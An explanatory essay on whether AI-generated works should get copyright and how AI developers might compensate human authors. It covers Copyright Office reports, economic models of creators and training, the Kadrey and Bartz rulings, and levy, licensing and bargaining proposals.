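Denying copyright to mass producers helps novelists only a little, because the producers can still sell their books without it. Denial works best against expensive generated works that other people want to copy, and does almost nothing about thousands of titles that each sell a few copies. Granting copyright might make some sellers more honest about using AI, but it would also let mass producers gain more from each title and bring more claims against other people.

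### The Copyright Office's reasons for refusing

In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office considered whether Congress should protect generated material as well as the parts a person created. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on what copyright should cover, and the vast majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate. The Office agreed and recommended no change.

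The Office argued that AI developers already have good reasons to build their systems. They can patent inventions, hold copyright in their software, keep methods secret, raise money from investors and profit from being first to market. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Office that "very little to no innovation in generative AI" comes from hopes of owning the output.

Google and others added that an AI system needs no incentive to create. That is true, but the person using it might need one. Xiyin Tang and colleagues argued more convincingly in their comments to the Office that users can compete with imitators even without legal protection, because each work costs them almost nothing.

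The U.S. Copyright Office also reasoned that protecting generated works would defeat the purpose of copyright if there were so many that they crowded out human ones. Readers would struggle to find anything inspiring, and authors who couldn't make a living would write less. The Authors Guild warned that equal protection would give producers of AI material "unfair leverage in the marketplace".

The flood of ebooks came even though raw AI text had no copyright. Copyright might have made it bigger, but nobody has measured by how much. The number of new ebooks without detected AI has held steady, so the prediction that authors will write less hasn't come true for books so far.

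A few commenters feared that producers would move to countries with more generous laws, leaving American artists to compete with cheap foreign AI works. The Office replied that countries' laws did not yet differ much, and that the US Constitution would bind it even if they did. A producer would also gain little by moving, because a seller in London has no more right than one in Ohio to stop an American from reprinting raw AI text.

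### The case for granting copyright

Supporters of copyright in generated works told the Office that protection would lead people to create more works, which would benefit the public. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub said that works made with AI tools are harder to sell if nobody knows whether copyright protects them. A publisher might not pay an editor, an illustrator and a fact-checker to improve a generated guidebook, for example, if a rival could reprint most of the text the next day.

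The other argument is that denying copyright in generated works rewards people for hiding their use of AI. Cooper, in *The AI Authorship Distraction*, points out that two songs can sound alike and have different rights only because AI generated one of them. Since nobody can tell which one by listening, a musician who keeps quiet about using AI probably keeps the copyright, while one who admits it may lose it.

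Cooper, who makes experimental music with AI, thinks disclosure is almost useless. Saying a song involved AI doesn't reveal whether the software cleaned up a vocal or wrote the whole thing. Someone who did most of the work could also lose rights for failing to keep old files. Even a novelist who never used AI might need her drafts if she sued a pirate who claimed a chatbot had written her book.

Cooper would stop asking how much a person contributed to a work if it is plainly an original artistic or literary work and there is no confusion about its stated author. This would end the guesswork but have serious drawbacks. Someone with 10,000 generated songs could own the copyright in all of them, and a songwriter accused of copying one could no longer defend herself by showing that AI wrote the melody. Cooper recognises that mass production causes problems here, and says courts would have to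 reconsider how similar two works must be before one infringes the other.

Copyright protection would also remove only one of the reasons sellers hide their use of AI. Other reasons are that some readers avoid works made with AI and some platforms cut royalties for them, and copyright would not change either of these.

### Why an unprotected book can still make money

Suppose a generated book costs $10 to make and would earn $30 if nobody copied it. Without copyright, copiers may take a share *s* of that revenue, which leaves the producer with

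profit = 30 × (1 − *s*) − 10.

He makes money until copiers take more than two-thirds of the revenue. In general, the largest share he can afford to lose is

1 − cost ÷ revenue.

The less it costs to generate a work, the less its producer needs copyright to recover that cost. A novelist who spends $20,000 on a book that would earn $30,000 can lose only a third of that revenue to copying before she loses money. If AI cuts a producer's cost to $3 for a book that would earn $30, he can lose 90% of his revenue and still break even.

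Copiers are also unlikely to take two-thirds of the revenue from an ordinary title. They would have to find it, make a new cover and list it to earn at most $30, when they could generate their own book for $10. Copying is profitable when a title has proved popular, so the risk is to popular titles.

That matters to a producer whose hits pay for his failures. Suppose he makes 100 books for $1,000 in total. One earns $2,500, and the other 99 earn $500 between them. If copiers take 90% of the hit's revenue, he is left with $750 in revenue and loses $250 overall. If the same $3,000 came from 100 titles earning $30 each, copiers would probably leave them alone and he would keep his $2,000 profit.

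Denying copyright can therefore push producers towards quantity. Someone with $5,000 could spend it on one carefully edited book that rivals will copy if it succeeds, or on 500 cheap ones that nobody will bother to copy. Readers would probably prefer the edited book, but the cheap ones are a safer investment. The novelist might not mind, since a polished book could take more of her readers than 500 bad ones.

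A popular generated book stays on the market when rivals copy it. If they drive its price from $5 to $1, the producer suffers, but human novelists then have to compete with the same book at a lower price.

Characters and brands are different because much of their value comes from licensing. A company that generates a cartoon fox can sell the picture book without copyright in the fox, but a toy maker has little reason to pay for a picture that anyone can use. Trademark law may protect the fox's name as a brand, but it won't stop people from reprinting the book. The company can avoid these problems by paying an illustrator to design the fox, which is probably the most direct way that denying copyright creates work for human creators.

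Copyright sometimes also determines whether a seller gets paid. The U.S. Copyright Office has said that songs without a human author don't qualify for the licence under which the Mechanical Licensing Collective collects songwriters' royalties. A producer who obeys that rule loses those royalties even if nobody copies his songs.

Some evidence suggests that buyers of commissioned art care about ownership. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites a study by Li, Cheah and Kim, who found that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US court ruled that AI-generated art had no copyright. The fall doesn't show that human artists gained. Some customers may have hired an illustrator to get exclusive rights, but others may have stayed with AI because it had become cheaper.

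### How output rules and training rules interact

Yang and Zhang built a mathematical model to study both how much protection generated works should get and how much developers should pay to train AI on human works. The regulator sets both rules at the start. An AI company then offers its system to many creators of varying skill. In each of two periods, every creator chooses whether to make a work by hand, generate one or make nothing. Between the periods, the company can improve its system by training it on good human works.

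In Yang and Zhang's model, a creator of skill *x*, between 0 and 1, has a chance *x* of making a good work by hand. With AI, the chance is a weighted average of the system's quality and the creator's skill, so AI helps unskilled people most. A good work is worth 1 to the public. In their charted examples, they assume its maker can collect 0.6 of this with full copyright. Handmade works cost 0.30 to produce and generated ones 0.05. AI quality starts at 0.4 in some of the charts and counts for 60% of the weighted average.

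If the law lets a generated work earn 60% as much as an equally good handmade one, a writer of skill 0.8 should work by hand:

by hand: 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.18

with AI: 0.6 × 0.6 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8) − 0.05 ≈ 0.15

With full protection, the AI option rises to about 0.29, so she switches to it. The table extends this calculation to all creators and to the training stage, assuming the company has no older works left to train on. The payment in the last column is 0.2 for each good human work used in training.

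| Earnings of a generated work relative to an equally good human one | Creators working by hand at first, if training is free | Later AI quality if training is free | Later AI quality with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 44% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 26% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.83 |

When copyright protection for generated works is weak, many people still work by hand, and charging the AI company for their works only makes training more expensive. When protection is full and training is free, everybody uses AI, so the company has nothing new to train on and its system never improves. If the company has to pay for training, about 30% of creators return to working by hand. But if the payment is very high, the company stops buying works and creators get nothing for them.

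The conclusions change when the company has plenty of older works to train on. Letting it train for free then produces the best AI and the greatest total benefit, whatever protection the output gets. Full protection for generated works also maximises the total benefit if AI is already good, but if AI is still poor, protection can do harm by encouraging people to make cheap, bad works.

The best level of protection also depends on the regulator's aims. When new training material is scarce, a regulator who cares only about consumers should choose the weakest protection, while one who wants the greatest total benefit should choose much stronger protection. Yang and Zhang add that strong copyright for generated works may make little sense in the US if the law there lets developers train for free.

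Yang and Zhang find that stronger protection raises creators' income when training material is plentiful or free, but their "creators" include everyone who uses AI. The writer of skill 0.8 gains from full protection only if she gives up writing by hand. If she doesn't, she still earns 0.18, because generated works in the model don't take sales from handmade ones. Losing those sales is the novelist's main complaint, so the model can't show whether copyright in generated works would hurt her.

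Yang and Zhang also assume that people can tell generated works from human ones. They cite labelling laws in China and California, and suggest penalties for lying. Without reliable detection, producers who lie can claim full protection, while honest ones get less. A regulator that chose the first row of the table might then get results closer to those in the last row.

### Does AI need human creators?

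In *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, the finance scholar Jiasun Li (2024) argues that AI can never completely replace human creators because it depends on new human work. People in his model either create something for their own use or get it from AI. AI is worthless if nobody creates, because it has nothing to learn from, but if everybody creates, it becomes so good and cheap that some people switch to it. The share of people who create therefore settles where both options are equally attractive.

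Suppose a human work is worth $10 to the person who wants it and costs $6 to make. AI costs $1 to use, and its output is worth $10 times the share of people who still create. The balance is

10 − 6 = 10 × share − 1,

so half of the people create. If AI becomes free, the share falls to 40%. (Li's summary says that cheaper AI would raise the share, but his equation implies the opposite.)

In this example, everyone ends up $4 better off than if they had nothing, the same as if AI didn't exist. The average would be about $4.63 if 75% of them created their own work, but each creator could then gain by switching to AI. People who create improve AI for everyone else without being paid, which is a reason to pay them when their work is used for training but has little bearing on copyright in the output.

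Li's result is less comforting for professionals than it sounds, because it shows that some human work survives but not how much. A few thousand writers could be enough to keep AI useful, and nobody in the model earns a living from their work.

Li's model also produces a different result from Yang and Zhang's, in which human work can disappear entirely. The results differ because Li treats an AI system that gets no new material as worthless, while Yang and Zhang assume it stays as good as it was. Li's assumption suits news, which goes out of date in days. Yang and Zhang's is more realistic for romance novels, because a system trained on books up to 2026 could still write a passable one in 2036.

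Li accepts that his conclusion may not hold if AI learns directly from the physical world. Developers can also improve systems with user feedback, as Yang and Zhang acknowledge, so new novels aren't the only source of progress.

An AI developer may not need any particular novelist's work, even if it needs the work of novelists as a group. In *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, Liang and Lu (2026) say that an output depends on a book if the AI could not have produced it without that book. They prove that this dependence eventually disappears as the collection of works grows, provided that highly unusual works are rare enough. A novelist who writes much like her competitors therefore has little power to bargain with a developer on her own. If very original works keep appearing, however, some outputs may always depend on a single author.

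### Protecting only what a person contributed

The United States already denies copyright in raw AI output, and Elmahjub defends this approach. He treats the public domain, the body of works that anyone may use, as the starting point, so people who want to own raw AI output must show that the public would benefit. He thinks they can't. Ownership would also restrict later artists' use of an enormous amount of material.

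The approach rewards people for what they write themselves and leaves those who generate thousands of songs with little they can honestly claim. However, it relies on applicants to disclose what AI made.

Elmahjub describes a proposal by Sun to give AI-assisted works "thin" protection, which usually stops only very close copying, and to leave fully generated works free for anyone to use. This would reduce the threat to a songwriter whose melody merely resembles one in a large catalogue, but someone would still have to find out which works are fully generated.

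### A separate standard for AI-assisted works

Some critics say the Copyright Office already applies a double standard, because it expects AI users to foresee and control the result more closely than painters or photographers do. One response is to openly adopt a stricter standard for people who use AI. Applicants would disclose the generated parts, and AI companies would give the Office a database of everything their systems had produced. Examiners could compare a submitted novel with the original output to see what the person had changed.

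Searching a database of recorded outputs could work far better than trusting applicants when the output is unedited and the AI company cooperates. But a determined mass producer could avoid the check by running an open model on his own computer, where no company records the output. Honest users of commercial systems would then face the closest checks. The database would also contain private letters and unfinished manuscripts, and the Office would need money to search it.

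A stricter standard could also discourage a novelist who uses AI for small tasks. ASCAP asked for a law stating that a human author keeps her copyright if her use of AI is insignificant. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks existing law already ensures this, but a clear statement would take little effort and might reassure the novelist.

### A shorter right

Congress could instead create a sui generis right, a special right outside copyright with its own length and limits, as it has done for computer chip designs and boat hulls. The Copyright Office says those examples are a poor guide to AI because people have seldom used the rights. Most commenters who discussed creating such a right for AI-generated works opposed it.

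Supporters would give generated works a shorter term, but mass-produced books may earn most of their money early. Suppose a title earns $20 in its first year, $7 in its second and $3 in total after that. A two-year right would cover $27 of the $30, or 90%, so it would give the producer almost as much incentive as a 50-year right. It would still free the work for other people much sooner.

A short right could encourage honesty for the same reason. A producer who admitted using AI would be protected while he earned that $27, so he would gain little by lying to get full copyright. He might still lie to readers or platforms.

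How much a special right for generated works would burden institutions depends on its details. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, suggested that such a right might bring faster, cheaper registration and require less proof of which parts AI made. Those features would help honest users but also make it easier to register 10,000 songs. To limit the harm, Congress could make the right cover only exact copying and rule out statutory damages, so that a producer could stop piracy but not threaten a songwriter over eight similar notes.

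### A temporary bar

A government could refuse all protection for generated material until it has a reliable way to identify human contributions. In the United States this would change little for raw output, which already has no copyright. It would matter more in Britain, where section 9(3) still applies, and in China, where some courts have protected images made from prompts.

A temporary bar on copyright in generated works would leave institutions with fewer claims to handle, but examiners would still have to catch people who hid their use of AI. If works made during the bar could gain protection once it ended, producers would have a reason to stockpile them and claim them all at once. Limiting any new right to works made after the bar ended would avoid this.

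One practical advantage of waiting is that a right is easier to grant later than to take away. Britain's section 9(3), for example, is still in force although hardly anyone seems to use it.

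## Can AI developers be made to compensate human creators?

Someone who mass-produces books with AI owes a novelist nothing if he copies nobody, but the company that developed the AI may have copied her book to train it. Courts can make a company pay for unlawful copying. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate websites. Authors have had less success arguing that developers should pay because AI-generated books take their sales. A federal judge accepted that argument in principle in 2025 but ruled against the authors, who had offered no evidence for it.

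### From lost sales to a copyright claim

Under the legal theory of market dilution, a developer copies books to train a model, and people then use the model to write new books that don't reproduce anybody's sentences. Readers buy some of these new books instead of the copied ones, whose authors earn less as a result.

Only the copying can break the law, since anyone may compete with a romance novelist. The developer will usually claim fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. US judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. If a judge counts dilution by a flood of competing novels as harm under the fourth factor, the developer is more likely to lose the defence and have to pay for the copying.

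If the author had registered her book in time, she wouldn't then have to prove how much she had lost. She could claim statutory damages, ordinarily at least $750 a book, even if dilution had cost her only $30. For 100,000 such books, the developer would owe at least $75 million. An author who registered too late could claim only her actual losses and the developer's profits from her book, and both would be hard to prove.

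Someone who mass-produces books with AI could also sue a developer for training on them. He would have no claim over unedited AI text, but if he had creatively rewritten part of each of 200 novels and registered them all in time, he could ask for 200 awards totaling at least $150,000. A novelist with one book could ask for one award of at least $750.

### What Judge Chhabria decided

Thirteen authors, most of them famous novelists, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate collections and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the training claim in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

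Chhabria thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal in most cases, because AI could "flood the market" and weaken people's incentive to create. He thought Robert Caro's celebrated *Master of the Senate* would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson would lose some, and ordinary romances and spy novels could lose many. He was less sure about memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. He also feared that AI books would stop "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed, according to Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors Revenge*.

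The authors, however, had mainly argued that Llama could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Llama couldn't reproduce enough of their text to matter, and he held that they had no legal right to the market for licensing books as training data. Counting lost fees would also be circular, because every unpaid use deprives the owner of a fee she could have charged if the law required one.

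The thirteen authors who sued Meta barely mentioned dilution and offered no evidence of it. According to *Book authors made the wrong arguments in Meta AI training case*, Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on their sales. That testimony is weak evidence about dilution in general, since Judge Chhabria expected AI to hurt famous novelists least. But the authors presented no better evidence, so Meta won the training claim without a trial. Chhabria said that any "meaningful evidence" of dilution would have kept their claim alive, according to Mondaq's *From Input to Impact*. His ruling affects only those thirteen authors.

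Chhabria dismissed the idea that rulings against developers would stop AI development. A developer that loses a fair use case can usually buy a licence and carry on, and Meta expected its generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years.

### Copying, teaching and competing

Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train Claude. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* explains that he held that training on legally acquired books was fair use but keeping a permanent library of pirated ones was not. He compared the authors' complaint about competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works".

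Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because one person can use an AI model to generate countless books with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* makes the same objection. Both are right about the scale, but scale alone doesn't show that copyright law should count this kind of harm. A very successful writing school could also ruin many novelists without owing them anything.

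Opponents of the dilution theory say that copyright protects an author's expression, not her share of the market. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), Anna Kang of the Authors Alliance, a group that defends fair use, describes the group's argument that dilution is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, adds that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, can't stop readers from buying other people's romances.

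The US Department of Justice sided with the developers in a court filing on 1 September 2026, calling the dilution argument "deeply flawed". Its lawyers argued that training a model and generating text with it are separate uses, so a judge considering the training should ignore the output. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), they also argued that a generated book does no relevant harm merely by being in the same genre as a copied one.

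The point about separate uses is weak when a company trains a model to sell its output. The argument about genre is stronger. If dilution counts against fair use, a historian who photocopies fifty biographies for her research might lose the defence because her own book will compete with them. The Authors Alliance warns that the theory could spread beyond AI in this way. Supporters can answer that it affects only people who copy. A developer that licensed its training books could help its customers flood the market with romances without owing the other novelists anything.

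The US Copyright Office had backed the theory in May 2025, a month before Chhabria's ruling. In a report on AI training, it read the market factor broadly and warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute markets for similar works. It concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) notes. The Office considered non-commercial research likely to qualify and copying from pirate sources to generate competing material unlikely to, at least where licences were reasonably available. The report is advisory, so judges can disagree with it.

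### The cases since *Kadrey*

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against a developer, but it didn't depend on dilution. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a research service, to train a competing search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held on 29 September that this was not fair use. Ross sold the tool to Westlaw's customers, and some law firms switched. In a dilution case, the developer's users make and sell the competing books.

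Ross's tool also generated no text and only returned passages from judges' opinions. The court stressed this difference from generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), which opposes the dilution theory, notes that the court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". But Chhabria and Alsup both thought training a language model was highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books.

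Music publishers are suing Anthropic in California for training on song lyrics. At a hearing on 21 October 2026 the judge seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that AI "mash-up" lyrics might qualify (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

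The court may consider dilution more fully in a group of New York cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, which were still pending in late November. The plaintiffs include the New York Times and the novelists George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. At least 44 of the 56 briefs filed by outside groups discuss dilution. In one, creative workers' unions quote an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about losing Amazon sales as the company's models improved. The prediction could help show that the company foresaw the harm, though not that any plaintiff suffered it.

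### What the sales data can and can't prove

Authors now have much better evidence than the *Kadrey* plaintiffs offered. Chakrabarty and colleagues show that AI-heavy novels sell in commercial quantities and that launch earnings for books with no AI text fell in most genres, though their data can't establish how much of that fall AI caused. The figures also support Chhabria's guess that the best-known authors are safest, since AI-heavy books made up 20% of the sample but only 10% of the top-selling 5%.

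The study covers self-published fiction, so it can't settle what happened to biographies or magazine articles, or to the famous, traditionally published authors who tend to bring these lawsuits. Nor does it link the lost sales to a particular developer. An author who wanted to measure the harm from one company's copying would need something like this:

loss = fall in income × share caused by AI × share of that caused by this company's model × share that depends on the copied books.

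Suppose the novelist's income fell by $1,000, AI caused half of the fall, one company's model accounts for 30% of that, and the model would have taken 20% fewer of her sales if the company had trained it only on books it had permission to use. Her loss from that company's copying is

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = $30.

The last number is the hardest to find, because a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels might write romances that sell almost as well. Researchers could train one model with the disputed books and one without, then compare what readers would pay for the novels each produces. The earlier experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests that copied books can matter, since readers liked AI passages more after the model was trained further on one author's works. But one author has much more influence in that kind of training than in training on millions of books.

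A judge may not need a figure for each author. When Chhabria applied the market factor, he asked what would happen if everyone were allowed to copy in the same way, so a plaintiff could rely on the combined effect of several developers' copying.

### Settlements and licences

Anthropic's settlement with the *Bartz* authors compensates them for piracy, not for competition from AI. Mills reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) that a court approved it in July 2026. It covers roughly half a million books and pays their owners about $3,000 per book before legal fees. *Training on Trial* (2026) calls it one of the largest settlements in the history of US copyright litigation. But a developer can avoid this kind of claim by buying one copy of each book and scanning it.

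Owners qualified for payment only if they had registered the book within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic downloaded the books in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so people who mass-produce novels with AI had almost no eligible books. Human authors who hadn't registered their books got nothing.

Developers can pay authors through licences without a lawsuit, but licences are hard to arrange for millions of books. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them, enough to pay $500 each for 200,000 books. The company then found that individual authors, not publishers, usually held the right to license a book for AI training, and that no organisation could license those rights collectively for them. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, calls licensing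 at internet scale impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the same court that robust licensing markets already exist. Both can be partly right, since a developer can sign a contract with a news publisher far more easily than with every self-published novelist.

Justice Department lawyers objected that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage, Albanese reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI* (2026). They also feared that only the largest companies could afford it. Large fixed fees could indeed shut out smaller companies, but a fee set as a percentage of revenue would cost a small company little.

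Mass producers could try to sell licences too. A developer has little reason to license generated romances when it can produce its own, but it might license them unknowingly as part of a distributor's catalogue of 100,000 titles. If it paid the same amount for every title, someone with 200 generated books would receive 200 times as much as a novelist with one.

### A levy or a compulsory licence

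In 2023, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on companies that offer AI systems able to replace human writing, music or art. Collecting societies would spend the money on supporting human authors. Nobody would have to prove which books a company had copied, so the levy, unlike dilution lawsuits, would still bring in money if every developer trained only on licensed works.

Sag's brief argues that individual rights are poorly suited to the collective harms of dilution. That is a good argument against settling the matter book by book in court, but it makes a levy look more sensible, because a levy would spread the money across the whole profession that bears the harm.

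Under a compulsory licence, the law lets developers train on protected works without asking, but they must pay a rate that a public body sets. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed such a scheme in a December 2025 working paper. Developers could use any work to which they had lawful access, and would pay royalties to a central body, which would distribute them to creators. This would solve Meta's problem of finding every owner, but authors would lose the right to refuse.

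Either scheme needs a rule for dividing the money, and a careless rule could reward the people whose output prompted the scheme. Suppose a $10 million fund serves 5,000 novelists with one book each and 25 mass producers with 200 generated books each. Each generated book sells half as many copies as a novelist's book.

| How the fund divides the money | Each novelist | Each mass producer |
|---|---|---|
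| Equally per title | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| By copies sold | $1,333 | $133,333 |
| Equally per person | $1,990 | $1,990 |
| Only for human-written books | $2,000 | $0 |

Paying only for human-written books would protect novelists best, but the fund would have to catch people who lied about using AI. If the fund instead paid each person the same amount, it would not need to detect AI text, and a mass producer would gain little from releasing more titles, though he could still try to claim under several pen names. A fund could also award grants for work in progress, which would help a novelist who needs a year to finish a book.

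Users would pay part of the cost of a levy. If AI companies raised their prices, a disabled novelist who dictates to an AI system would pay more, while a mass producer who runs a free model on his own computer might not.

### Bargaining as a group

Even if developers had to get every author's permission, they might pay too little. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which creators have strong rights and can sell their work to an AI company without trouble over contracts. The company still underpays them, because it is the only large buyer and can hold the price down.

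A simplified version shows why. Suppose that each unit of quality in a novelist's work is worth $10 to the company, and that producing *q* units costs her *q*²/2 dollars. She keeps improving the work until the next unit costs as much as the price *p*, so she supplies *p* units. The company's profit is

(10 − *p*) × *p*,

which is highest at a price of $5. She therefore supplies 5 units, although improving the work up to 10 units would be worth the cost.

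Dai and colleagues found that this underpayment discourages the most original creators most, compared with what would be best for society. The company prefers representative material because it also provides information about many similar works, so it marks down unusual books the most, despite their scarcity. The researchers call this the "originality penalty". They also warn that as AI improves, people rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Training on that work can then make the AI worse, even if the company keeps buying new material.

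They propose an intermediary that would negotiate for all creators and divide the money according to what each contributes. In the example above, it could pay the novelist $10 for each unit of quality, minus a fixed $25. She would then supply 10 units, receive $75 and keep $25 after her costs, twice what she kept before. The company would pay $75 for work worth $100, so its profit would stay at $25.

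A mass producer should get very little from such an intermediary, because another generated romance adds almost nothing to what the model can do. But Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator makes and what that effort is worth. A real intermediary might have to count titles or words, which would favour mass producers. Authors who agree on prices may also break US antitrust law, so Congress might need to exempt them.

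### When does an output owe something to a book?

Liang and Lu propose using their idea of dependence as a test for infringement. An output would infringe a book's copyright if the AI could not have produced the output without that book, even if the two were not alike. Under current law, a court would ask whether the two texts are substantially similar, so it would usually allow a convincing imitation of an author's style.

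Suppose novels differ only in how funny they are, on a scale from 0 to 10, and an AI system can write anything between the least funny and the funniest book it was trained on. Those books score 2, 3, 7 and 9. Without the novel at 9, the system could write nothing funnier than 7, so every output above 7 depends on that book. Every output below 3 depends on the novel at 2. Outputs from 3 to 7 depend on no single book, so their makers would owe no compensation.

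Authors at the edges would therefore have a claim, while an author of typical romances would not, even though generated romances compete with hers most directly. The test rewards the originality that the AI company in Dai and colleagues' model underpays. But it can't replace the present rule against copying. If an AI system reproduced a novel at 5 word for word, its developer would owe the author nothing under this test, because the system could have written at that level without her.

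Mass producers couldn't earn much from the test, but they could weaken other people's claims. Suppose one uses the system to write a novel at 8.9, and the developer adds it to the training data. The system could then write anything up to 8.9 even if the original novel at 9 were left out of the data, so the original novel's author would lose nearly all of her claim. The mass producer would gain no claim, because the system could already write his book before the developer added it. A court could prevent this by removing generated works from the training data when it applied the test, but it would first have to identify them.
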